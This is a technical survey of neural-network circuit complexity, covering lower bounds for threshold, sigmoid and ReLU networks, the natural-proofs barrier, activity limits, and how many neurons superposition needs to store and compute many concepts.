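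| Proved by | Lower bound, up to small factors | Hard function |
|---|---|---|
| Kane and Williams | n^1.5 hidden units, n^2.5 connections | Andreev's function, computable in linear time |
| Tamaki; Alman, Chan and Williams | n² hidden units | A function in E^NP |
| Chen, Tal and Wang | n^2.5 hidden units | A function in E^NP |
| Nag | n³ connections, later n^3.5 | A function in E^NP |

The bounds for E^NP rely on Williams's algorithmic method, which derives the limits of networks from fast algorithms that analyse them. If an algorithm can estimate how often the XOR of two networks of a given size outputs 1, somewhat faster than by trying all 2ⁿ patterns, then some function in E^NP has no network of that size. If every function in E^NP had one, a small network could encode an exponentially long solution to a problem and output any requested bit of it. The estimation algorithm could check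 this solution without reading it all. We could then solve some problems so fast that it would contradict the time hierarchy theorem, by which computers can solve more problems when given more time.

The algorithms from 2016 replace the output unit with polynomials of degree about √m, where m is the number of hidden units. They save time only if this degree is below n, so they no longer help when m reaches n². Chen, Tal and Wang first fix most of the inputs, which usually reduces n^2.5 undecided hidden units to about n². Different ways of fixing the inputs leave exponentially many different networks, but they found that a list of about n^(10 log n) polynomials covers almost all of them. The algorithm can therefore prepare the list in advance and look up the right polynomial for each network.

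*Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ∘ THR and THR ∘ THR* (Nag, August 2026) adapts this method to count connections. It shows that a network needs about n³ connections to do even slightly better than guessing on a certain function in E^NP. This bound neither implies nor follows from the bound of n^2.5 hidden units. Each hidden unit can have up to n + 1 connections, so n³ connections could belong to only about n² units, while n^2.5 units might have only one or two connections each.

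The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich objected that language models seemed to have written Nag's paper, that it was very hard to read, and that it did not properly credit Chen, Tal and Wang. Nag rewrote the paper, added the missing credit, and checked one version of the theorem in the proof language Lean, starting from nine results in earlier papers. A second paper by Nag raises the exponent for connections to 3.5, which also implies about n^2.5 hidden units.

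Even so, nobody has ruled out that networks with one hidden layer and polynomially many units can compute every function in E^NP. Most researchers believe such networks can't even compute every function that an ordinary computer can compute in polynomial time.

### Three or more layers

With two hidden layers, Andreev's function is too easy to compute to give a superlinear bound. Kane and Williams made it harder by passing the table through an error-correcting code before looking up the entry. If the output unit takes an unweighted majority vote, the new function needs about n^1.5 units and n^2.5 connections. A computer can still evaluate it in polynomial time. In November 2026, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* described the bound on units as still the best known for three-layer networks with polynomial weights.

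For larger fixed depths, the best lower bounds on units are linear, such as the one for inner product, and the best on connections are only slightly superlinear, such as the one for parity. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks showed that parity needs at least n^(1+cθ^(−d)) connections for n inputs and d layers, where c is a constant and θ is about 2.41. According to *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026), nobody has improved this value of θ in decades. If c is 1, the formula gives 1,001 connections for 1,000 inputs and ten layers.

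An additional layer can matter more than the type of unit. *Depth-d Threshold Circuits vs. Depth-(d + 1) AND-OR Trees* (Hatami, Hoza and colleagues, 2022) describes a function that d + 1 layers of AND and OR gates can compute with O(n) connections. A threshold network with d layers needs more than n^(1+γ) connections to compute the same function, where γ is positive but shrinks exponentially with d.

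A slightly stronger lower bound at every depth would imply a much stronger one. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký studied problems that can be divided into smaller copies of themselves, such as composing a list of n permutations of five objects. Suppose a network with a fixed number of layers could do this with n^100 units. We could then divide the list into blocks of length n^0.001, compose each block with a small copy of the network, and repeat this on the results. A thousand rounds would be enough, and they would use fewer than n^1.1 units in total.

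Proving that this problem needs n^1.1 units at every fixed depth would therefore prove that no polynomial number of units is enough. It would also separate two major complexity classes, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ consists of the concepts that threshold networks with polynomially many units and a fixed number of layers can compute, and NC¹ consists of the concepts that logical formulas of polynomial size can express.

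Lower bounds for threshold networks could also come from studying how the inner-product grid factors. A program can multiply a vector by an N × N grid quickly if the grid is the product of two grids with few nonzero entries. For the inner-product grid, the best known factors have about N^1.443 nonzero entries. *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (Alman and Li, 2025) shows that proving the factors need at least N^(1+ε) nonzero entries, for any fixed ε above zero, would give breakthrough lower bounds for threshold networks.

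### The natural-proofs barrier

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed a feature shared by the lower-bound proofs of their time that may explain why the bounds have stayed so low. These "natural" proofs also provide an efficient algorithm that can distinguish easy functions from random ones (Loff, Sherif and colleagues, 2026, *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*). For sign-rank, the algorithm can test how close the rows of a function's grid are to being at right angles. Most random functions pass this test, and functions with low sign-rank fail it.

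A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a short secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell it from a random function. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed candidates that threshold networks with polynomially many units and a fixed number of layers can compute. If these candidates are secure, no natural proof can show that a concept is beyond all such networks, because the test in that proof would distinguish the candidates from random functions.

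The barrier may also apply to very small circuits. *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions and Tight Barriers* (Fan, Li and Yang, 2021) proves that if pseudorandom functions exist, circuits of ordinary two-input gates can compute them with only 2n + o(n) gates, where o(n) is a term that grows more slowly than n. The paper also identifies a related barrier to arguments like Allender and Koucký's. Many techniques for turning a slightly superlinear bound into a breakthrough can't be combined with lower-bound proofs that treat the circuit as a black box.

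The algorithmic method finds a hard function by comparing what can be computed in different amounts of time. It avoids the original barrier because it doesn't provide a test that random functions pass. The reliance on comparing computing times is also why its hard functions lie in E^NP and are unlike any concept a monitor would look for.

### How many units must be active at once

Theorists also measure a network by its energy, which is the largest number of units that are on for any single input. The name is an analogy with the brain, where active neurons use much more energy than silent ones. A network with exponentially many units can compute any concept with at most one unit on for each input.

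Uchizawa and Abe (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy*, proved a general limit on this trade-off. Take a network with 2n inputs, s units, d layers including the output unit, and whole-number weights of size at most w. If at most e units are ever on, where e is at least 10, and the concept's grid has rank r, then

log r ≤ e·d·(log s + log w + log n),

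where the logarithms are to base 2.

The proof again works by counting blocks. If at most e of the s units can be on at once, there are at most about s^e possible sets of active units. Fixing one of these sets fixes how much earlier units contribute to each later unit's total, so each unit then depends only on the inputs and is on in at most 2nw + 1 blocks of the grid. Adding up these blocks over all layers and all possible sets gives an upper bound on the rank.

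A good test is coincidence detection, where the inputs form n pairs and the concept holds when both neurons in at least one pair are on. Without a limit on activity, n AND units and one OR unit are enough, which is 1,001 units for 1,000 pairs. But all of these units are on when every input is on.

The concept's grid has rank r = 2ⁿ − 1, so log r is almost exactly n. If at most ten units may be on and no weight is larger than 1,000 in size, a two-layer network for 1,000 pairs needs at least 2⁵⁰/10⁶ units, or about 1.1 billion.

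Uchizawa and Abe also give a construction that divides the pairs into (e − 1)(d − 1) groups and assigns each group an exponentially large set of units, at most one of which is on at a time. With ten active units and two layers, there are nine groups of about 111 pairs, and each group needs about 2¹¹¹ units. The construction's weights are somewhat larger than 1,000.

| Layers, including the output unit | Units required by the inequality | Units in the construction |
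|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 billion | about 10³⁴ |
| 3 | 11,000 | about 10¹⁸ |
| 4 | 34 | about 4 × 10¹² |

The bound and the construction are far apart in this example because they match only up to a constant factor in the exponent. In both, the exponent depends on the product of the number of layers and the number of active units allowed, so adding layers has much the same effect as allowing more active units.

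The same limit applies to the concept "the two lists of inputs are identical", whose grid also has an exponentially large rank. Uchizawa and Abe extended the inequality to units with graded outputs rounded to a fixed number of bits, counting a unit as active whenever its output isn't zero. The limit on log r then becomes O(e·d·(log s + log w + log n)³), so these networks also need exponentially many units if depth, activity and weights are all small enough.

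## Do neurons with graded outputs need fewer units?

The two best-studied kinds of graded unit are ReLU and sigmoid units. A ReLU unit outputs its total z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Both can imitate threshold units. Krishnan and Mossel (2026) note in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* that two ReLU units can replace one threshold unit if z is always a whole number, because ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is then 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 when z is negative. A sigmoid unit comes close to a threshold unit if we multiply its weights by a large number.

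Networks of graded units may need far fewer units than this, because the lower bounds for threshold units don't apply to them. The slicing argument requires that, for each edge of the cube, at least one first-layer unit's output changes along that edge. A single sigmoid unit with a weight of 1 on every input meets this requirement, and the number of inputs that are on can be computed from its output.

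Comparisons that use real-valued inputs can exaggerate the advantage of graded outputs. Pan and Srikumar (2015), in *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, proved that replacing one hidden layer of ReLU units can take exponentially many threshold units. For example, ten ReLU units can test whether the positive numbers among ten inputs add up to at most 1. The boundary of this region has 1,023 flat faces, one for each nonempty set of inputs, and a single hidden layer of threshold units needs a unit for each face. But if every input is 0 or 1, one threshold unit is enough, because it only has to test whether at most one input is 1.

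### Separation

A network computes a concept with separation ε if its output is at most some threshold θ on every negative input and above θ + ε on every positive one. In *On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits*, Maass, Schnitger and Sontag point out that without separation, an arbitrarily small change in one unit's output could reverse the answer.

Separation is noticeable if it is at least 1/n^k for some constant k. The realistic case combines noticeable separation with weights that are at most polynomial in n. In a sigmoid network with d layers, s connections and no weight above W, a small change in the inputs grows by a factor of at most about (sW/4)^d. If the number of layers is fixed and s and W are polynomial in n, this factor is also polynomial, so the number of digits the units need grows only like log n. Without such limits, a network could depend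 on differences too small for any hardware to represent.

These conditions also limit how much graded outputs can reduce the number of units. We can replace each sigmoid with a staircase of threshold units, which keeps the number of layers the same and increases the number of units only polynomially. Computing inner product mod 2 with one hidden layer of small-weight threshold units takes exponentially many units, so this lower bound also holds for sigmoid units.

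### Parity takes fewer connections

With one hidden layer, sigmoid units do little to reduce the number of connections needed for parity. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* shows that, under the realistic conditions, parity on n inputs takes between n²/log² n and n² connections, up to constant factors, which is the same range as for threshold units with small weights.

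The lower bound holds because parity has order n. Suppose a network has E connections, and let c be a cutoff on the number of inputs a hidden unit reads. A unit that reads at most c inputs is a polynomial of degree c. At most E/c units read more than c inputs, and a ratio of polynomials of degree about log² n closely approximates each of them. The sum of all the units is then close to a ratio P/Q of degree about c + (E log² n)/c, which has the correct sign because the network has noticeable separation. The product PQ has the same sign as P/Q, so its degree must be at least n, and P/Q must have degree at least n/2. Setting c to about √E log n gives the bound on E.

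With a second hidden layer, every symmetric concept needs only O(n) connections. For 1,000 inputs, the first hidden layer has one sigmoid unit, which gives each input a weight of 1/1,000. Its output rises from 0.5 when no input is on to 0.731 when all are, and each additional active input raises it by at least 0.00019. The second hidden layer has 1,000 units. Each receives only the first unit's output, multiplies it by about 110,000, and compares the result with a different cutoff, so the k-th unit is close to 1 if at least k inputs are on and close to 0 otherwise. For parity, the output unit adds these units' outputs with alternating signs.

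This sigmoid network has 3,000 connections, while the design with one hidden layer of 1,000 threshold units has 1,001,000. No threshold network of fixed depth can compute parity with O(n) connections. But the sigmoid network still has 1,002 units, and at any fixed depth, the known lower bounds on the number of units for parity are nearly the same for sigmoid and threshold networks when the weights are polynomial.

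### Folding the count

ReLU units can compute parity with very few units per layer if the network is deep enough. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) uses a construction by Matus Telgarsky that repeatedly folds a range of numbers in half. With eight inputs, let m be the number that are on. The first fold is

2·ReLU(m) − 4·ReLU(m − 4),

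which rises from 0 to 8 as m goes from 0 to 4, then falls back to 0 as m goes from 4 to 8. Applying the same function to the result makes the second fold, and applying it again makes the third.

| Inputs on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one fold | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After two folds | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| After three folds | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

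After three folds, the result is 8 for odd counts and 0 for even ones. Each fold takes two ReLU units, so the network has six hidden units. For 1,000 inputs, ten folds are enough, which takes 20 hidden units and 2,038 connections. The first layer has two units, whereas a strictly layered threshold network needs at least 40 in its first layer. The chain of threshold units from the earlier section has ten units, but each must be connected to all 1,000 inputs.

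With only one hidden layer, ReLU units lose most of this advantage. A layer of n units can compute the parity of n inputs, according to *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026). A lower bound in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) implies that computing it for 1,000 inputs takes at least 250 ReLU units if each unit gives all inputs the same weight.

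A single periodic unit can compute parity. If m inputs are on, sin(πm − π/2) is 1 when m is odd and −1 when m is even, so the unit needs only a weight of π on each input and a bias of −π/2. Modular addition is similar, but the output is the remainder after dividing a sum by p. Huang and Li prove that two sine units with biases are enough for any p and for sums of any length.

The number of units is a poor measure of a periodic network's complexity. A single sine unit with one adjustable weight can have unlimited capacity, meaning that for any k, there are k whole numbers it can divide into positive and negative cases in all 2^k ways. A periodic unit's weights may also need many digits. If we round π to 3.14 in the parity unit but leave the bias exact, the unit is wrong whenever at least 987 of the 1,000 inputs are on.

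### A lower bound for three layers

Some functions need many units even when the outputs are graded. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* gives an explicit function that, under the realistic conditions, needs about n^1.5 units and n^2.5 connections in a three-layer sigmoid network. The function is a version of the one Kane and Williams used to prove similar bounds for threshold units.

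The function has 2n inputs. The first n choose one of 2ⁿ concepts, any two of which agree on close to half of all patterns. The other n inputs are split into about log n · log log n groups, and the parity of each group is one input to the chosen concept, as in Andreev's function.

Fixing all but one input in each group at random makes most threshold units constant, but a sigmoid unit still varies slightly, and later layers could amplify that variation. The new proof therefore replaces the unit with a Taylor polynomial, which matches the unit's value and slope at a point, and also its curvature and higher derivatives as more terms are added. For example, if a sigmoid unit's total input z stays within 0.1 of zero, approximating its output by the constant 0.5 gives an error of up to 0.025. The polynomial 0.5 + z/4 has an error of at most about 0.00002, and subtracting z³/48 reduces this to about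 0.00000002.

1. After the random fixing, most first-layer totals either stay in a narrow range or lie so far from zero that the sigmoid is almost flat. The chance that a given unit does neither is about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.
2. Polynomials of degree about log n/log log n can replace all the well-behaved units, with errors too small to affect the output.
3. A weighted sum of polynomials is another polynomial, so each second-layer unit receives just one polynomial, plus the outputs of the remaining first-layer units. If the network began with far fewer than n^1.5 first-layer units, far fewer than n remain. We can then describe each second-layer unit and everything that feeds it, to sufficient accuracy, in fewer than n/2 bits.
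4. By a version of the discriminator lemma, some second-layer unit must have a noticeable advantage in detecting the chosen concept. There are at most 2^(n/2) descriptions, and each can have such an advantage on only a few of the 2ⁿ concepts, because the concepts are so different from each other. Some concept is therefore left over, and the network can't compute it.

### Concepts with a proved gap

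The first proved gap between sigmoid and threshold units that holds under the realistic conditions concerns two majority votes. Maass and colleagues showed that five sigmoid units can detect whether exactly one of two groups has a majority, whatever the size of the groups. With one hidden layer, no fixed number of threshold units can do this for groups of every size.

The sigmoid network uses the curvature of its units. Let u and v be the two groups' signed distances from their thresholds, scaled down to small numbers, so that each is positive when its group's majority holds and negative when it doesn't. Then u and v have opposite signs exactly when |u − v| is greater than |u + v|. For a suitable constant s, two sigmoid units with totals s + x and s − x have a combined output that depends only on |x| and rises with it. One pair uses x = u − v, another uses x = u + v, and the output unit compares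 them. The gap disappears if the threshold network gets another layer, because it then needs only one unit for each majority, one for AND and an output unit.

Other gaps hold at any depth. Bhaskar DasGupta and Georg Schnitger studied the concept "the square of the number of active neurons in one group is at most the number active in another". A fixed number of sigmoid units can compute it with one hidden layer, but threshold networks of any depth need Ω(log n) units.

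The gaps are larger for selection and inner product mod 2 if we let sigmoid networks have unlimited weights and don't require separation. In selection, log₂ n neurons give a position in a table of n neurons, and the concept holds if the neuron at that position is on.

| Concept | Threshold units | ReLU units | Sigmoid units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection from n neurons | Ω(n/log n) | O(√n) | O(√n) |
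| Inner product mod 2 of n pairs | Θ(n) | Θ(n) | O(√(n log n)) |

For selection, the saving requires more than one hidden layer. If we fix the table and try every position, the network's answers reproduce the table. The table neurons affect the network only by shifting the units' biases, so the network must be able to produce all 2ⁿ tables by changing only those biases. A sigmoid network with one hidden layer and s units can do this only if n is at most about s log s, so s must be at least about n/log n. For sigmoid networks of any depth, Pascal Koiran's weaker lower bound is n^(1/4) units.

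*Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (Vardi, Reichman and colleagues, 2021) proves that computing inner product exactly takes Ω(n) ReLU units at any depth. Approximating it with a root-mean-square error of 1/20 still takes Ω(n/log n). The halving argument for threshold units explains the bound for exact computation, because each halving also stops a ReLU unit's total from changing sign. The unit's output is then either always zero or the sum of a row number and a column number, so the next unit's total has the same form and we can repeat the step. A sigmoid doesn't preserve such sums, so the argument fails for sigmoid units.

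Sigmoid units can compute inner product by multiplying large numbers. For example, if the first neurons in three pairs are 1, 1, 0 and the second neurons are also 1, 1, 0, the first list becomes the number 110 and the second, reversed, becomes 011. The product 110 × 11 is 1,210, and its hundreds digit, 2, is the number of pairs with both neurons on. A sigmoid network can approximate each multiplication with four units. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* divides the n pairs into about √(n log n) blocks, multiplies the numbers for each block, adds up the products, and uses more units to extract the binary digit that gives the parity. The number of layers grows with n.

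### What precision and noise do to the savings

The multiplication method needs extreme precision. With 1,000 pairs in 100 blocks of ten, each digit needs about ten bits, so the sum of the products has up to 190 bits. The answer is the 91st bit from the right. To read it, the network must represent the sum to about one part in 10³⁰, while standard 64-bit floating-point numbers are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶.

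A lower bound can also depend on unlimited precision. Krishnan and Mossel consider a function of n inputs that multiplies the square roots of different primes, one for each active input. A ReLU network with n + 1 layers and a fixed number of units per layer can compute it exactly. With width w and depth d, exact computation requires w^d to be at least proportional to 2ⁿ. But a threshold network with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many units can compute the first n binary digits of the answer.

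Even a noticeable separation between outputs can be too small for low-precision hardware. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart. The sum unit in the parity network with 3,000 connections has outputs between 0.5 and 0.731, so it can take only 60 different values, too few to distinguish 1,001 counts. We could divide the inputs into 40 groups of 25, compute the parity of each group, then compute the parity of the 40 results. The outputs for neighbouring counts would then be far enough apart, and the network would still have close to 3,000 connections, but it would need more layers.

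Noise in the inputs is harder to deal with. If each of 1,000 inputs has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2. An error of half a count is enough to change the parity, so the folding network and the sine unit would do little better than guessing. A separate threshold unit for each input could remove nearly all the noise before the network adds up the inputs, but this would add 1,000 units to a folding network with only 20 hidden units.

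## How many neurons are needed to compute many concepts at once?

The bounds so far concern networks that compute one concept, but a layer of a language model computes many. If every concept needed its own neuron, a layer of 10,000 neurons could compute at most 10,000 concepts. Superposition lets concepts share neurons, which works because only a few concepts apply at any one time.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe each concept (they write "feature") as having a direction in activation space. They model the activation vector as the sum of the directions of the concepts that hold. In a layer of n neurons, at most n directions can be at right angles to each other. With more than n concepts, some directions overlap, so a detector for one concept also responds to others. This unwanted response is called interference.

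Two neurons can store three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120° apart. A detector for a concept measures how far the activation vector points in that concept's direction.

| Concepts that hold | Reading for a concept that holds | Reading for a concept that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | 1 | −½ |
| Two | ½ | −1 |
| All three | 0 | – |

A threshold of ¼ gives the right answer for every concept unless all three hold. The directions then cancel, and the layer looks the same as when none holds.

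Elhage and colleagues found a similar dependence on sparsity when they trained small networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually active, the network stored only the two most important. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general case, in which there are far fewer active concepts than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts, and far fewer concepts than possible combinations of them. Sparsity here limits how many concepts are active at once, whereas the energy bounds described earlier limit how many units are active.

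### Storing concepts takes few neurons

A high-dimensional space can hold an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. If each concept gets a random pattern of +1s and −1s over 10,000 neurons, scaled to length 1, a standard bound on random sums shows that about 72 billion patterns can fit with every overlap below 0.1. When at most five concepts hold at once, the reading is above 0.6 for each of them and below 0.5 for all the others, so a threshold separates the two groups.

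A layer can therefore store m concepts with only O(log m) neurons if the number that hold at once is fixed. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the root mean square interference is at least about 1/√n when concepts far outnumber the n neurons, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. A threshold can remove errors of that size, but a purely linear readout can't.

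### Counting the possible tasks

Computing new concepts from stored ones takes far more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bound for this problem. In their main example, a task is a list of m pairs of inputs, and the network has to output the AND of each pair in list order. One architecture must be able to perform every such task when we change only its weights. The input encoding and output readout stay fixed, because otherwise the readout could reorder the outputs.

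1. Fix a set of m pairs. We can list them in m! different orders, and each order is a different task.
2. If the weights take up B bits in total, there are at most 2^B ways to set them. Two tasks can't share a setting, because the same weights always produce the same outputs. B must therefore be at least log₂(m!), which is about m log₂ m − 1.44m.
3. A square layer, with n neurons that each read n others, has n² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, B is at most a constant times n². The network therefore needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons per layer.

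Computing a million ANDs requires at least 18.5 million bits of weights, so a single square layer with 16-bit weights must have at least 1,075 neurons.

The bound still holds if the network makes some mistakes, but we have to choose the test inputs carefully. Most patterns with two active inputs contain none of the listed pairs, so a network that always answers "no" would be right on nearly all of them. Adler and Shavit instead use m test patterns, each turning on the two inputs of one listed pair. Suppose the network may be wrong on a share ε < 1/2 of these patterns. They select a collection of tasks in which any two require different answers on more than a share 2ε of the patterns. The network's answers are then closer to the correct answers for its own task than to those for any other task in the collection, so the weights still identify the task. The collection can contain at least ((1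 − 2ε)m)! tasks. With a million ANDs, allowing 10% errors lowers the requirement from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million.

Conversely, a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n concepts. For n = 10,000, that is roughly ten million, ignoring the constant factor. Counting the bits in one square layer of 16-bit weights gives a limit of about 65 million. These figures are about 1,000 and 6,500 times the number of neurons, but both are less than a thousandth of the 72 billion concepts the same layer could store.

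### Computing ANDs on shared neurons

Nine neurons can compute 12 ANDs if we arrange the neurons in a three-by-three grid. The three rows, the three columns and the six diagonals (which wrap around at the edges) make 12 groups of three neurons, and no two groups share more than one neuron. We assign one AND to each group and connect both of the AND's inputs to all three neurons with weight 1. Each neuron is a ReLU with a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of its active inputs minus one, or zero if none is active.

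To read an AND, we average the outputs of its three neurons. If both of its inputs are on, the average is at least 1. Other inputs can also turn on some of these neurons, but if no more than three of the 24 inputs are on, the average for a false AND is at most ⅔, so a threshold of 0.8 always gives the right answer. With four inputs on, the average for a false AND can reach 1, and no threshold on the average works.

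Adler and Shavit's construction uses the same idea on a larger scale, with random groups of neurons that they call output channels. The inputs are in superposition too, so the network first recovers them approximately and routes each to the right channels. After computing the ANDs, it averages over each channel and writes the result into a new shared code. Thresholds then remove the remaining interference. The recovery and routing steps involve large matrices, but we can multiply these in advance, so the finished network contains only n × n matrices.

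An input that appears in many pairs would send signals into too many channels. For a million ANDs, the cutoff is about 32 pairs per input. Adler and Shavit give each input above the cutoff its own random group of neurons and use the overlap between two inputs' groups as the channel for their AND. Pairs with one input above the cutoff and one below it need a third method.

The full construction has a fixed number of layers and uses O(√m log m) neurons, which is within a factor of √(log m) of the lower bound. It makes no errors, so we can chain copies of it to any depth. However, it assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by O(v·2^v·log m), where v·2^v is 10,240 for ten active inputs.

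In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use overlapping input groups to compute the AND of every pair of N inputs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and turns on when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a pair, we average the neurons that read both inputs.

| | Adler and Shavit | Hänni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
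| Task | Any list of m pairs | All pairs of N inputs |
| Readout | The same for every task | Chosen for each pair from the weights |
| Accuracy | Exact after thresholding | Within a chosen error ε |
| Neurons, inputs in superposition | O(√m log m) | About √N/ε², up to powers of log N |

The √N result doesn't conflict with Adler and Shavit's bound, even though the bound would seem to require more than N neurons for the roughly N²/2 pairs, because "all pairs" is a single task and any reordering happens in the readout. If each input has its own connection to the layer, the number of neurons grows only like a power of log N, but the power is large. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ N, the main factor in the formula, is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

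A network can also compute all the concepts in its readout. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give every AND its own threshold unit and count only the neurons that store the inputs. If ten out of a million inputs are on, the leading term of their formula for reading every AND correctly is about 1,400 neurons. But the readout has about half a trillion units, one for each pair of inputs.

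### What the bound doesn't cover

Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that can perform any task in a family. It doesn't imply that a particular task or concept needs many neurons. The earlier counting argument for single concepts has the same limitation. A trained language model performs one task, which might have a short description. Adler and Shavit suggest that training one architecture on differently shuffled texts might produce enough distinct functions for a similar bound to apply to language models, but they don't prove it.

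The size of the family also depends on whether the order of the outputs matters. If we accept them in any order, the tasks differ only in which pairs they contain, and the bound is weaker. If the network also has to compute all pairs, only one task is left and the bound disappears.

The bound comes from the amount of information needed to specify which inputs go to which outputs, not from nonlinearity. The AND of two inputs is linearly separable and has order 1, so one threshold unit can compute it. Adler and Shavit prove the same bound for networks that only move m concepts to new positions, copying one input to each output. A high-order concept would add its own requirements.

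Sparse activity is probably essential. Adler and Shavit credit Ryan Williams with observing that a single layer with far fewer than m/log m neurons can't compute m ANDs on all input patterns unless the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is false. This conjecture concerns how long it takes to find two strings of bits that have no 1 in the same position.

### What trained networks learn

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Results from experiments on small networks are mixed, starting with the disputed case of "compressed computation".

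Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the term in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any time. The trained network had a smaller error than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced the improvement to the experiment's design. The network had a residual connection that carried the inputs along slightly overlapping random directions. In effect, this added a small mixture of the other inputs to each target output, and the network reduced its error by fitting the mixture. The improvement vanished when the team removed the mixture. A network already trained with the mixture also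 returned to the error of the obvious strategy when training continued without it.

Changing the measure of error gave a different result. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixture and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. (Stefan Heimersheim worked on all three papers.) Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one input and none on another, or an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors total 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, which favours ignoring one input, while the fourth powers total 1 and 0.82, which favours spreading the error across both.

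With squared error, the network again ignored half of the inputs, but with the fourth power of the error it handled all 100 about equally well. The obvious strategy's loss was 28 times as high. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved the activity caused by one input to the neurons of another, the strongest output became the second input's in every pair they tested. The outputs were about 81% of their correct size, because weaker outputs also cause less interference.

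Borobia and colleagues found the same contrast in 400 small networks. With squared error, the worst-stored concepts weren't linearly separable even when very few concepts were active. With fourth-power error, every concept they checked in their widest, 400-neuron networks stayed separable with up to about ten active. The choice of loss therefore seems decisive, at least for the nearly identical artificial tasks used in both studies.

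Networks trained to compute ANDs also learn to share neurons between them, though not always in the same way as the constructions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute all 4,950 ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. After training, every neuron was connected to every input with a weight close to one of two values, typically 0.1 and −0.25, so there are four types of neuron for any pair of inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are as follows.

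| Inputs on | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the outer two columns, subtract the middle two and multiply by 4, we get 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The readout averages over many neurons of each type to reduce interference from other inputs. When ten or more inputs were active, networks began to depart from this method, and some just added the two inputs together.

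Other networks come closer to Adler and Shavit's design. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on formulas that are ORs of ANDs. The inputs of an AND often had positive weights on the same set of neurons, as in an output channel, and accuracy broke down when the formula had too many ANDs for the channels to fit. Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes a network that learned to give each token a random-looking set of neurons. It treats a token as present if all the token's neurons are on, so it occasionally includes an absent token because other tokens have turned on all its neurons.

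These results show that training can produce shared circuits, but a successful probe isn't enough to identify one. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable by a weighted sum, so a probe could find an AND that the rest of the network never uses.

### What sharing does to a single concept

When concepts share neurons, a layer computes more concepts than it has neurons, and each concept spreads over several neurons or even the whole layer.

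| Network | Neurons per concept | Neurons used by each concept | Concepts served by each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-by-three grid | 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network | 0.5 | 5 to 7 | 10 to 12 |
| Newgas's network with 1,000 neurons | 0.2 | 1,000 | 4,950 |
| Adler and Shavit's construction for a million ANDs, ignoring constant factors | 0.02 | 20 | 1,000 |

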